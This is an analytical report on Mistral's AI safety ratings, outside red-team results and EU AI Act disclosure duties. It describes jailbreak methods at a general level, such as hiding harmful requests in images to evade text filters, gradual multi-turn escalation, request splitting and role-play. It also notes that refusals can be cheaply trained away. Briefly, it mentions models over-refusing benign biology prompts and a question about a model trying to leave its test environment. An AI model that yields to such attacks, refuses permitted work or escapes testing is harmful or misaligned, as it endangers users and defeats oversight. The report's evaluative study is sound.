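The Future of Life Institute graded Mistral for the first time in July 2026, in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is an independent nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and information the companies supplied. They used the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

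Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's assessment, with an F and a score of 0.33. It got an F in risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, and governance and accountability. Its best grade was a D- for information sharing. Anthropic came first with only a C+ and a score of 2.66.

Mistral's exact rank shouldn't matter much. DeepSeek, just above it, scored 0.47 and also got an F overall, and six of the nine companies failed on existential safety. Mistral is much further behind the leading companies. On safety frameworks, for instance, OpenAI received a C+ and Anthropic a B-.

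Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the institute had contacted Mistral many times but the company never answered its questionnaire. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a report from the news agency AFP, adds that Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer either. All three still scored higher than Mistral, so not answering the questionnaire can't fully explain Mistral's lower score.

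Mistral objected that the institute had designed its criteria for closed models. In Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, the company argued that the ranking penalises open-weight models because the businesses that use them can build their own safety controls. It also said it complies with the AI Act.

The results give this objection some support. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish many open-weight models, and all three finished in the bottom half. It would also be unfair to mark a developer down for failing to monitor downloaded copies.

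But Mistral could publish a safety framework or report a risk assessment before it releases any weights, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. A company's governance also doesn't depend on how it distributes its models. The Stanford team found that open-model developers tended to score higher than closed-model developers, so open weights are not generally a disadvantage in such ratings.

Mistral may be complying with the AI Act, as it claims, despite its F grade. A panel that relies mainly on public evidence wouldn't see documents sent only to the AI Office or to customers, so the grade doesn't show whether Mistral has met its legal obligations.

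### Disclosure and safety

The Stanford index scores disclosure, so a developer can earn points for reporting poor safety results. Stanford CRFM gives an invented example of a good answer for each indicator. In the example for indicator 48, on risk tests, a developer reports an attack success rate of 12% on bioweapons design. A developer that reported 90% would earn the same point.

A cautious developer that published nothing would score zero, so Mistral's low score does not establish how often its models refuse dangerous requests.

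The Future of Life Institute's rating measures safety more directly, because it covers risks and current harms as well as openness. But it grades companies rather than individual models, and most of its areas concern company policies and governance. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores "are not certifications" of how safely individual models perform in use. The institute published its grades three months before Mistral opened the preview of Large 4.

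Poor disclosure still makes it harder for customers to assess a model's risks. In 2025, a bank choosing between IBM's Granite 3.3 and Mistral's Medium 3 could read IBM's risk results, repeat the tests and dispute the findings. For Medium 3, it would have had to design and run its own tests, and Mistral's standard terms didn't allow it to probe the model's defences.

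## What have outside tests of Mistral's models found?

In 2025 and 2026, security companies and university researchers disguised harmful requests and got several of Mistral's models to answer most of them. In tests that also covered other developers' models, Mistral's usually ranked at or near the bottom. The best-known finding, that two Mistral models were sixty times as likely as American rivals to produce text about child sexual exploitation, is much less reliable than the general pattern.

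### Enkrypt AI's test of the Pixtral models

Enkrypt AI is a Boston company that sells safety testing and filters for AI systems. In May 2025 it published a red-team study of Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large (version 25.02), Mistral's two models for reading images as well as text. The *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) covers child sexual exploitation material (CSEM) and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and compares the Pixtral models with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

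Enkrypt wrote 500 prompts about child sexual exploitation material (CSEM) and 200 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The CSEM prompts covered sexual acts with minors, exploitation material itself, blackmail and grooming. The CBRN prompts covered making, handling and spreading the weapons. Enkrypt then turned each prompt into an image paired with text, and moved the harmful instruction into the image so that the text looked harmless. A filter that reads only text would miss such a request. The models answered only in text.

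Human reviewers judged the answers, and Enkrypt calculated an attack success rate from their judgments. Across the two Pixtral models, an average of 68% of prompts produced harmful content, and the rate for CBRN prompts was 90%. Enkrypt charts the two models separately, but its text gives only these combined figures. The text gives no rates for GPT-4o or Claude, but says the Pixtral models' rate was 60 times theirs for CSEM and 18 to 40 times theirs for CBRN.

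A ratio like this depends heavily on how often the safer model fails. If one model fails on 60 of 100 prompts and the safer model fails on one, the ratio is 60. If the safer model fails on two, the ratio drops to 30, although that model is hardly any less safe.

A rough estimate from Enkrypt's own figures suggests that the CSEM ratio rests on only about five failures by the rival model. If the 68% covers all 700 prompts, about 476 of them succeeded. At the 90% rate, 180 of the 200 CBRN prompts succeeded, which leaves 296 of the 500 CSEM prompts, or 59%. A model that fails one-sixtieth as often would fail on about five of those 500. (If the 68% is a plain average of the rates for the two subjects, the CSEM rate is 46% and the rival fails on about four.) With four failures instead of five, the ratio would be 74, and with six it would be 49. The 95% margin of error on five failures in 500 gives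 a ratio anywhere from about 25 to about 140.

Enkrypt's figures for the CBRN ratio are inconsistent. The report's summary gives 40 for both models, a later passage gives 18 for Pixtral Large, and the press release, Enkrypt AI (2025), gives a range of 18 to 40. The most natural reading, 18 for Pixtral Large and 40 for Pixtral 12B, conflicts with the 90% average failure rate that Enkrypt reports for the two models. Even if Pixtral 12B failed on every prompt, a ratio of 40 would mean the rivals failed on 2.5% of prompts. Pixtral Large would then have failed on 45%, and the two Pixtral models would average only 72.5%. The report also lists the Anthropic model as Claude 3 Sonnet in one place and as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a different model, in others.

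The Pixtral models' absolute failure rates are bad whatever the right ratio is. Even if the rivals had failed on 50 of the CSEM prompts, ten times the estimate above, the Pixtral models would still have failed about six times as often.

### What Enkrypt counted as a failure

For CSEM, the reviewers looked for "implicit compliance, suggestive language, or failure to disengage". This broad standard is sensible for a subject where a model should end the exchange early, but it means that the success rate doesn't measure how often the models wrote exploitation material. In the one CSEM example that Enkrypt published, with most of the text blacked out, both models provided an answer, presented it as information for prevention, and included a warning that the conduct was illegal.

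For CBRN, the reviewers assessed the quality and relevance of the answers and whether they broke policy. The report does not describe weapons specialists checking whether the answers were correct, or anyone comparing them with what a person could find in a library. The 90% therefore measures how readily the models answered, not how much they would help someone build a weapon.

Enkrypt also tested the Pixtral models as Mistral supplied them, whereas OpenAI trained gpt-oss not to refuse before testing it. Enkrypt's results therefore mostly concern people who would try a few tricks on a model but wouldn't retrain it. These people probably far outnumber those who would retrain one.

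The argument about uplift doesn't apply to much of the CSEM, because a sexual description of a child is harmful whether or not it teaches the reader anything.

### Access, commercial interest and replication

Enkrypt tested Pixtral Large through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for running other companies' models, and Pixtral 12B through Mistral's own platform. A host can filter a model's inputs and outputs. If either host did so here, the model would have done worse without the filters than Enkrypt measured. Enkrypt doesn't explain how it accessed GPT-4o and Claude, and those services may have had filters too. In that case, the study compared two filtered products with two models that had little or no filtering. That's a fair comparison for a business choosing between the services, because it would buy the filters along with the model. It's less useful to researchers who want to know how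 well each company trained its model to refuse.

Enkrypt also has something to gain from alarming results, because it sells products for the continuous red-teaming, monitoring and context-adaptive filtering it recommends. According to its press release, it tested several models that handle both images and text and chose to focus the report on Mistral's two, adding that such risks can occur in any model of this kind. Writing up only the worst of many tested models can exaggerate how unusual they are, even if every number is correct.

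This is a reason to want someone else to repeat the study, but not a reason to dismiss it. Outsiders can't simply rerun the test, because Enkrypt has published very few of its prompts. It could hardly have published more, given the subject matter.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), an academic comparison of Pixtral, GPT, Claude and Qwen models, partly supports Enkrypt's results. The Claude models refused most often, which helped give them low harm scores. Pixtral Large refused slightly less often than the older and much smaller Pixtral 12B. These findings match Enkrypt's on which developer's models are more cautious, but they can't confirm a factor of sixty or any other specific ratio.

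### How Mistral and Thorn replied

*Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*, by Davies for Euronews, quotes a Mistral spokesperson as saying that the company has "a zero tolerance policy on child safety" and reports that it would examine Enkrypt's results in detail. The spokesperson did not dispute Enkrypt's method or numbers, called red-teaming for child sexual abuse material essential, and said Mistral was partnering with Thorn on it.

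Thorn, the non-profit with which Mistral had made its child-safety commitments a year earlier, gave a different account of the help Mistral had cited on the subject of the study. Its spokesperson told Davies that Thorn was in discussions with Mistral but wasn't working with it specifically on any red-teaming at the time. Mistral may have been describing work it expected to start soon.

### Cisco's test of Large 2

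In November 2025, researchers at Cisco, the network equipment company, published a broader comparison, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025). They tested one open-weight model from each of eight developers. They first sent each model 1,024 single-message attacks. Another model then held longer conversations with each of the eight, gradually steering it towards forbidden content. A language model judged the answers.

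Mistral Large 2, in its July 2024 version, had the highest failure rate of the eight on both tests. It failed on 22% of the single messages and 93% of the conversations. The smaller gpt-oss model from OpenAI failed on 6% and 40%, and Google's Gemma 3 1B, the best in conversation, on 15% and 26%. (Gemma 3 1B is a tiny model, so it may sometimes have passed because it couldn't follow what the attacker wanted.)

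The conversations used five general methods, such as gradually raising the stakes, splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or giving the model a role to play. Large 2 did worst on all five, with failure rates between 89% and 95%, so Cisco's results are unlikely to reflect a weakness to just one method.

Chang and colleagues suggest an explanation based on Mistral's own warning to users that Large 2 "does not have any moderation mechanisms". They see the same approach at Meta, which also expects developers to add their own safeguards. Meta's Llama 3.3 failed in 87% of conversations.

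Cisco also sells AI security products, and a disclaimer in the study presents the findings as evidence of the value of such products. The disclaimer adds that the judging model may have made mistakes in both directions and that repeating the tests may give different results. Cisco also defined failure more broadly than Enkrypt, counting cases where a model revealed its confidential instructions, for example. But Cisco tested eight developers' models with the same procedure, so its commercial interest gives it a motive to make all of them look bad and no obvious motive to single out Mistral. The researchers also found their result for gpt-oss roughly consistent with OpenAI's published jailbreak tests.

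Closed models can be about as weak in long conversations. Cisco later ran similar tests on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and their failure rates in conversation ranged from 7.9% to 88.3% (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Large 2's earlier result was just above that range. Models that did well on single messages did not always do well in conversation, so Conley and Chang (2026) argue in *Proprietary Problems* that a single-message score alone may not be enough for a safety decision.

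### Tests of Large 3

Mistral released Large 3 in December 2025, and the first academic attack on it came within the month. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) tested ten models from eight developers with an automated attack called TEMPEST. An attacking model writes several opening messages for each harmful goal. A judging model scores the answers for harm from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a success. The program drops the attempts that are going badly and continues the others for up to five turns each.

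The goals came from JailbreakBench, a public list of 100 harmful behaviours. Sixty are illegal activities such as fraud and writing malware, and there are ten each for misinformation, hate speech, violence and invasion of privacy. Young excluded child sexual abuse material and highly technical dangerous information, so his results aren't directly relevant to Enkrypt's two subjects.

TEMPEST is designed to overcome a model's refusals over several turns, but Large 3 gave a fully harmful answer for all 100 goals, on average in the first turn. The whole run took 893 queries, including those to the attacker and the judge. The runs against the two gpt-oss models took more than 24,000 queries each, and the attack succeeded on 73% of the goals with the larger model and 78% with the smaller.

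Like Mistral Large 3, Gemma 3 12B failed on all 100 goals, and four other models failed on at least 96. One of those four was Kimi K2, a Chinese model. Its failure rate fell from 97% to 42% when Young switched on its extended reasoning, which makes the model work through a problem before it answers.

The experiment's weak point is its judge, DeepSeek V3.1, which also wrote the attacks and was one of the ten targets. To check its scores, Young ran a separate safety classifier on 500 of the conversations, and the two agreed on 79% of them. DeepSeek rated 74 conversations harmful that the classifier rated safe, and 32 safe that the classifier rated harmful, so the reported rates are probably somewhat too high. But a lenient or severe judge would affect every model's results, and wouldn't easily explain why Large 3 gave in at once while MiniMax M2, which is Chinese like DeepSeek, held out for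 nearly 23 turns on average.

Large 3 also answered most biology research prompts in an outside test. *RefusalBench* (2026) put such prompts to several models in five different wordings and collected 180 answers for each wording. Large 3 refused at most one prompt in 180 under four of the wordings, but 36% under the other. Some of the prompts were borderline, and Large 3 must have answered practically all of those under the four wordings it rarely refused. It evidently has some tendency to refuse, but this depends more on a request's wording than on its content.

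Refusing fewer prompts isn't always worse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused between 94% and 100% of the same prompts, including at least 83% of those the benchmark classes as benign. A biologist with ordinary questions would get much more use out of Large 3. As the paper's full title states, ranking models by refusal rate can give the wrong order. A good model would answer the benign prompts and refuse the dangerous ones, which neither model does.

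### The AILuminate grades

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that develops AI benchmarks, gave the mildest verdict. Its AILuminate test covers twelve kinds of harm, including child sexual exploitation and weapons of mass destruction. The prompts imitate a user with bad or self-destructive intentions but no special skill at getting round safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test has more than 24,000 prompts per language, about half of them public and the rest for official tests.

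AILuminate grades a system by comparing it with a reference made from the two best small open models. A "Very Good" system gives less than half as many unacceptable answers as the reference, a "Good" one 0.5 to 1.5 times as many, and a "Fair" one 1.5 to 3 times as many.

MLCommons has graded three Mistral models. Two of them, Mistral Large 24.11 and Ministral 8B, both from late 2024, got "Fair" through the API in the English table of its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. Only one of the table's 15 entries got a lower grade. When MLCommons added a filter that checks the models' answers, both rose to "Good", the grade GPT-4o received. This supports Mistral's position that deployers can make its models safer themselves.

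A model graded "Fair" gives between one and six times as many unacceptable answers as one graded "Good", so Mistral Large gave at most six times as many as GPT-4o when people asked plainly. This doesn't refute the larger ratio Enkrypt found, because Enkrypt tested a different model, Pixtral Large, with different prompts. But the gap between two models can be large under one clever attack and modest in ordinary use.

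The other two Mistral grades are harder to interpret. In the French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Mistral Large 24.11 with its filter got "Very Good". But the French reference is different. Google's Gemma 2 9B got "Very Good" in English and only "Good" in French, so the same grade can stand for a different share of bad answers in each language. MLCommons' *Mistralai Mistral Large 2402* gives the original Mistral Large of February 2024 "Very Good" in English, but doesn't specify whether a filter was running. If no filter was running, Mistral's flagship dropped two grades in nine months.

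MLCommons cautions that its test can find serious weaknesses, but a model that gets a good grade may still have others. Mistral didn't opt out. In the French edition, MLCommons lists systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that it left out because their providers prohibit benchmarking or asked it to omit the results.

### Which results are comparable?

The table below also includes two smaller sources. 0din, which collects reports of ways to get round AI models' safeguards, rates Large 2 "High Risk" in *Mistral Large*, with a score of 7.3. The score is based on 16 evaluations from a single day in December 2025. Their ratings run from 1.4 to 3.8, so the overall score can't be their average, and it's hard to give it much weight. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested twenty models on questions about the rules that soldiers must follow, such as when they may open fire and how they must treat detainees.

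| Model | Test | Sample | Result | Who ran it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large 2402 | AILuminate, English | Official prompt set | Very Good; filter not specified | MLCommons |
| Mistral Large 24.11 | AILuminate, English | Official prompt set | Fair; Good with filter | MLCommons |
| Ministral 8B 24.10 | AILuminate, English | Official prompt set | Fair; Good with filter | MLCommons |
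| Mistral Large 24.11 | AILuminate, French | Official prompt set | Very Good with filter | MLCommons |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | Requests hidden in images | 500 CSEM and 200 CBRN prompts | 68% harmful overall; 90% for CBRN | Enkrypt AI |
| Mistral Large 2 | Single messages and conversations | 1,024 single messages, plus conversations | 22% and 93% failures | Chang and colleagues, Cisco |
| Mistral Large 2 | Jailbreak scorecard | 16 evaluations | 7.3, "High Risk" | 0din |
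| Mistral Large 3 | TEMPEST | 100 harmful goals | 100% failures | Young, University of Nevada, Las Vegas |
| Mistral Large 3 | Biology research prompts | 180 answers per wording | 0 to 0.6% refusals in four wordings; 36% in the fifth | *RefusalBench* |
| Mistral 7B, Ministral 14B, Mistral Small 24B | Military rules | Over 500 questions | 81%, 87% and 92% correct | *ARMOR 2025* |

Cisco's 93% failure rate for Large 2 and Young's 100% for Large 3 aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that Mistral's models have become easier to attack. Cisco and Young both tested DeepSeek V3.1 and the smaller gpt-oss model, and Young's failure rates were higher for each. DeepSeek failed in 80% of Cisco's conversations and on 99% of Young's goals. For gpt-oss, the figures were 40% and 78%. Either Young's attack was more successful or his judge was more severe, and that could explain the whole difference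 between Large 2 and Large 3.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Maple and colleagues found that some studies count any answer that isn't an open refusal, others require a real attempt to help, and others require an answer that achieves the harmful purpose. The same transcripts can therefore produce very different success rates. The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces the instructions for StrongREJECT, a widely used test, under which the judging model should "err on the side of giving higher scores" when it's unsure how convincing or specific an answer is.

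Maple and colleagues try to fix this by giving each answer two scores. The first measures whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the second measures whether it contains specific information that would help someone carry out the act. A model that condemns an attack and then explains how to do it would do well on the first score and badly on the second. Scoring Enkrypt's transcripts this way could distinguish answers that merely continued the conversation from those that gave usable instructions.

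The study tested eight open-weight models, none of them from Mistral. It selected models mainly by their number of downloads on Hugging Face and included only those available from a particular hosting company.

Comparisons between models are reliable only within a single study, where every model faced the same attacks and the same judge. Mistral Large 2 came last of eight models in Cisco's tests, and Large 3 tied for last of ten in Young's study. Mistral's unfiltered models received the second-lowest grade in the English AILuminate table. These results come from a security vendor, an academic and an industry consortium that used different prompts and judges, so it is unlikely that all three made the same mistake about Mistral.

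### Do the newer models do better?

None of these studies ran the same safety test on a series of Mistral's flagship models, which would be needed to determine properly whether their safety has improved. The closest comparison is between the two English AILuminate grades for Mistral Large, which fell from "Very Good" to "Fair", though the doubt about the filter applies to this comparison.

For Mistral 7B, the company's first model, the table lists only a score on military rules. It answered 81% of the questions in *ARMOR 2025* correctly, the lowest score of the twenty models, while the larger Mistral Small 24B reached 92%. The higher score shows progress in knowledge and reasoning, but it doesn't show that Mistral Small is harder to misuse, because a model can know the law of war perfectly and still help someone break it.

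None of the results in the table covers Small 4, Medium 3.5 or Large 4, so customers who use Mistral's current models have to rely on what Mistral reports. For Large 4, that is mainly a refusal rate of 96.6%, which may be a huge improvement on the model that failed all of Young's tests. Mistral's test reportedly took some of its goals from the list Young used, but nobody outside the company can compare the two results without knowing how far Mistral disguised the requests.

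Running TEMPEST on Large 4 would do much to settle the question. Young has published his code and settings, and he estimates that testing all ten models cost about $2,400.

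## What does EU law require Mistral to disclose, and to whom?

Mistral's current models have had little outside testing, so the disclosures the law requires matter more. The EU AI Act gives the developer of an ordinary general-purpose model four duties. Only one produces a public document, a summary of the training data, and none expressly requires safety tests. Two of the four do not apply if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence, as Mistral did with Large 3 and Small 4. Developers have heavier duties for models in the Act's systemic-risk class, which is meant for the most capable models.

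### The four duties

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current wording of all four duties. These duties apply to the provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than about 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of training compute) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. They exclude models that only transcribe speech, even above that threshold, so some of Mistral's specialised models probably fall outside Article 53.

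Mistral must draw up technical documentation that covers the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", and keep it up to date. Mistral has to provide it only when asked by national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, architecture, licence, training methods, data, computing power and energy use.

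Mistral must provide a separate set of information to companies that want to build the model into their own products. According to the Commission's guidelines on these duties (European Commission, 2025), such companies need to understand a model both to integrate it and to meet their own obligations under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum Mistral must tell them, which is less than it must tell the regulator. For example, Mistral must disclose the type and origin of the training data to these companies, but need not disclose how much electricity the training used. It can also withhold trade secrets.

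Article 53 requires more than the items listed in Annex XII. The information must also give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. This requirement is probably a customer's best legal argument for asking about safety. A company building a homework assistant for children on Large 4, for example, can hardly understand the model's limitations without knowing how easily a pupil could get it to produce sexual content. Mistral could reply that the Act doesn't define "limitations" and that Annex XII doesn't mention safety tests. The customer would still have a reasonable case, because the requirement would be redundant if completing the list were enough.

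The third duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under a 2019 directive, rights holders can opt their works out of text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The provider has to detect and respect those opt-outs. Article 53 doesn't require the provider to publish the policy, and the policy doesn't directly concern safety.

Every provider must publish a summary of the content it used for training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this should help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest to exercise their rights. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* cites a recital of the Act under which the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, and should take trade secrets into account. The template's three parts cover the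 model, its data sources and how the data was processed. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data*, a provider that continues to train a model after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner if there is a material change.

The summary has one item relevant to safety, in the part on data processing, where the provider describes how it kept illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, out of the training data. A model can write about child abuse without having seen such material in training, so this description can't replace a test of the finished model.

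The summary is still a considerable change for Mistral, which used to refuse to discuss its training datasets. The company must now publish one for any new general-purpose model, whatever the licence.

### The exemption for open models

Article 53(2) exempts some providers from the duties to document their model for the AI Office and to inform downstream providers. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets others access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. An exempt provider must still have a copyright policy, publish the summary and cooperate with the authorities. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

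This definition of openness is less demanding than the one many open-source advocates use. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* described Large 3 as "fully open source", while Liesenfeld accused Mistral of open-washing because it had documented none of the training data. Liesenfeld's objection doesn't matter under Article 53(2), because a provider can withhold its training data and code and still qualify, as long as the licence is free and the required files and information are public.

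The exemption rests on the idea that an open release already provides a good deal of transparency. Anyone can inspect the architecture and run the model, so the law doesn't also require a file describing it. According to the Act's recitals, published weights reveal little about the training data, which is why open models still need the public summary. Weights also don't reveal what tests the developer ran before release or what went wrong in them, but the exemption still covers that information.

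Outsiders can run their own tests on an open model, as Young did with Large 3. This may be better for a university than reading the developer's account, but a small company with no security staff would get much more from the account.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that qualifies for the exemption may require users to credit the developer or to pass the model on under comparable terms. It may also place proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. A licence doesn't qualify if it limits users to research or non-commercial purposes, forbids them to distribute the model, restricts use once a company has a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

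The provider can't charge for the model either. CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* summarises this condition as "no monetisation". Mistral charges for API access to Large 3, but customers can also download the same model and use it for free. The guidelines allow optional paid services of this kind.

*EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, notes that the guidelines aren't binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A provider that disagreed could take the question to the EU's courts.

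### Which of Mistral's licences qualify?

Large 3 and Small 4 are released under Apache 2.0, which easily meets the exemption's licensing condition because it mainly requires users to keep the licence and copyright notices. Mistral also published Small 4's weights, architecture and instructions. Small 4's model card includes a condition about third-party rights, but it mostly prohibits what is already illegal and is unlikely to make Mistral lose the exemption.

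The Mistral Research License, which covers the weights of Large 2, clearly fails, because the guidelines name its ban on commercial use as disqualifying.

Whether Medium 3.5 qualifies is less certain. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) quotes Mistral's description of the release as "open weights under a Modified MIT license". The ordinary MIT licence is about as permissive as Apache 2.0 and would qualify, so the answer depends on the modification. Mistral used the same licence name for Devstral 2, a coding model it released in December 2025. That licence withdrew all rights from companies with monthly revenue above 20 million dollars, which had to ask Mistral for a commercial licence. A similar clause would almost certainly disqualify Medium 3.5 too, because it would exclude a class of users unless they bought a separate licence. A modification that only required users to display Mistral's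 name probably would not disqualify it.

On the Commission's reading, Large 4 doesn't qualify for the exemption in Article 53(2), because firms selling access to models as a service need a separate licence from Mistral. The exemption requires a free and open-source licence, and the Commission's guidelines specifically rule out separate commercial licences for particular uses. This applies even if, as Mistral could argue, the restriction affects only a handful of hosting companies. The restriction also protects Mistral's own hosting business, so it can't count as a safety measure.

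The table shows how these rules apply to each model. It assumes that none of the models poses systemic risk, because a model that does loses the exemption whatever its licence.

| Model | Licence | Exempt? | Documentation for the AI Office | Information for downstream providers | Copyright policy and public summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large 3, Small 4 | Apache 2.0 | Yes | No duty | No duty | Required |
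| Medium 3.5 | Modified MIT | Depends on the modification | Required unless exempt | Required unless exempt | Required |
| Large 4 | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Very probably not | Required | Required | Required |
| Large 2 | Mistral Research License | No | Required by August 2027 | Required by August 2027 | Required by August 2027 |
| Medium 3 | Proprietary | No | Required by August 2027 | Required by August 2027 | Required by August 2027 |

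Mistral must provide fewer documents for models with more open licences. If Large 3 is an ordinary general-purpose model, Mistral has no duty to document the model's testing for the AI Office or to explain its limitations to the companies that build on it, even though Large 3 gave a fully harmful answer for every goal in Young's test. Large 4's restrictive licence is less convenient for some businesses, but it gives the model's other commercial users a right to more information.

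A company that modifies a model after its release can become a provider with duties of its own, but the CADE Project explains that, under the guidelines, this is expected mainly when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Training a model to stop refusing takes a tiny fraction of that, so somebody could download Large 3, remove its refusals and publish the result without having to document the change under Article 53, although other laws might apply to how people use it.

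### The Code's documentation form

The Code of Practice that Mistral signed has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Transparency chapter sets out how to meet the two documentation duties. Signatories must record everything listed in the Model Documentation Form by the time a model goes on the market, though they can use a different layout. They must update the record when the facts change and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model's release.

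The form marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. The table groups the items and omits national authorities, which have to request information through the AI Office.

| What the form covers | AI Office, on request | Downstream providers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, release date, licence and distribution | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture, inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes |
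| Acceptable-use policy and intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of the data, and how the provider cleaned it | Yes | Yes |
| Training method and the reasons for design choices | Yes | No |
| Amount of data, and checks for unsuitable sources and bias | Yes | No |
| Computing power and energy use | Yes | No |
| Results of safety tests | Not on the form | Not on the form |

Of the required disclosures, the account of checks for unsuitable data sources comes closest to safety testing. In it, the provider describes how it searched its training data for illegal content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images published without consent. Only the authorities can request this description. The acceptable-use policy forbids certain uses but doesn't describe how the model responds when someone attempts them.

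The form is narrower here than Article 53, which refers to the testing process and evaluation results. This seems to be because Annex XI requires a detailed account of evaluations and red-teaming only for models with systemic risk. The provider of an ordinary model can complete the form and say it has done what the Code requires. The AI Office could reply that Article 53 also requires test results, but the provider might then hand over capability benchmarks. The article does not require it to have tested an ordinary model for help with weapons or cyberattacks.

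The Commission could change this without a new law, because Article 53 lets it amend both annexes as the technology develops. For example, it could add red-team results to the list for downstream providers. Parliament or the member states could object, and the changes still wouldn't apply to models under the open-source exemption.

Signatories must publish contact details for requests from the AI Office and downstream providers. When the AI Office asks for information, it sets the deadline. A downstream provider can ask for more than the form contains if it needs the information to understand the model or meet its own obligations, and the signatory should answer within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional. This is more useful than the form to a company building on Large 4, which could ask, for example, how often the model tried to leave its test environment. Mistral might refuse part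 of the answer as a trade secret, but it would have to respond.

The public has no right to see this documentation. The chapter only encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of it. Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to protect the confidentiality of the information they receive, including trade secrets and source code. So if Mistral sent the AI Office a thorough file on Large 4, a journalist couldn't expect to get it from the Office.

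The chapter doesn't apply to models under the open-source exemption, so signing didn't commit Mistral to filling in the form for Large 3 or Small 4, as long as neither poses systemic risk.

### What signing changes in law

The four duties apply to every provider, whether or not it signs the Code. Signing gives a provider a recognised way to show that it meets them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign can use "alternative adequate means". Meta refused to sign in July 2025, so it has to explain to the Commission why its own methods are good enough, but it must provide the same documents as Mistral.

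The Code gives a provider weaker protection than an official European standard would. Under Article 53, a provider that complies with such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming it has met the duties the standard covers. Until a standard is available, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but doing so does not give it that presumption.

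Signing the Code has some practical advantages. In its guidelines, the Commission promises to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code, which makes its questions more predictable. It must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A company that has not signed can expect more requests for information, because the Commission knows less about how the company works.

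Signing the Code proves very little about a company's documentation. Breaking a commitment in the Code isn't a separate offence, so the Commission would have to show that the company broke the Act. The AI Office also doesn't approve the documentation before a model's release. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. The other four each ranked well above Mistral in at least one of the two transparency and safety ratings of 2025 and 2026. Signatories can all follow the same Transparency chapter and still publish very different amounts of information about safety.

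### The dates and the 2026 Omnibus

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models put on the market from that day. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The AI Office couldn't enforce the duties until 2 August 2026.

Mistral 7B, Large 2, both Pixtral models and Medium 3 came out before August 2025, so they have the longer deadline. Large 3, Small 4, Medium 3.5 and Large 4 came out later and had to comply from the start. Mistral's duties for Large 4 probably began on 6 October 2026, when it opened the preview to the public, rather than three weeks later, when it released the weights, because offering access through an API counts as placing a model on the market.

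Even with the extra two years, Mistral may disclose little about its oldest models. The Commission's template lets a provider omit information about an older model's training if recovering it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided it states and justifies the gap. Mistral might use that option for its first model, which it trained in 2023, when the company was a few months old.

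In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July. It did not change Mistral's four duties, although people often describe it as a postponement. The Commission's text of the Act marks every passage that the Omnibus changed, and Article 53 has no such marks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms that the Omnibus did not affect the start of enforcement on 2 August.

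The Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those companies use to select job applicants or assess credit. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The delay affects Mistral indirectly. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system on a Mistral model will need facts about the model to meet its own obligations, but the delay gives it less reason to demand them now.

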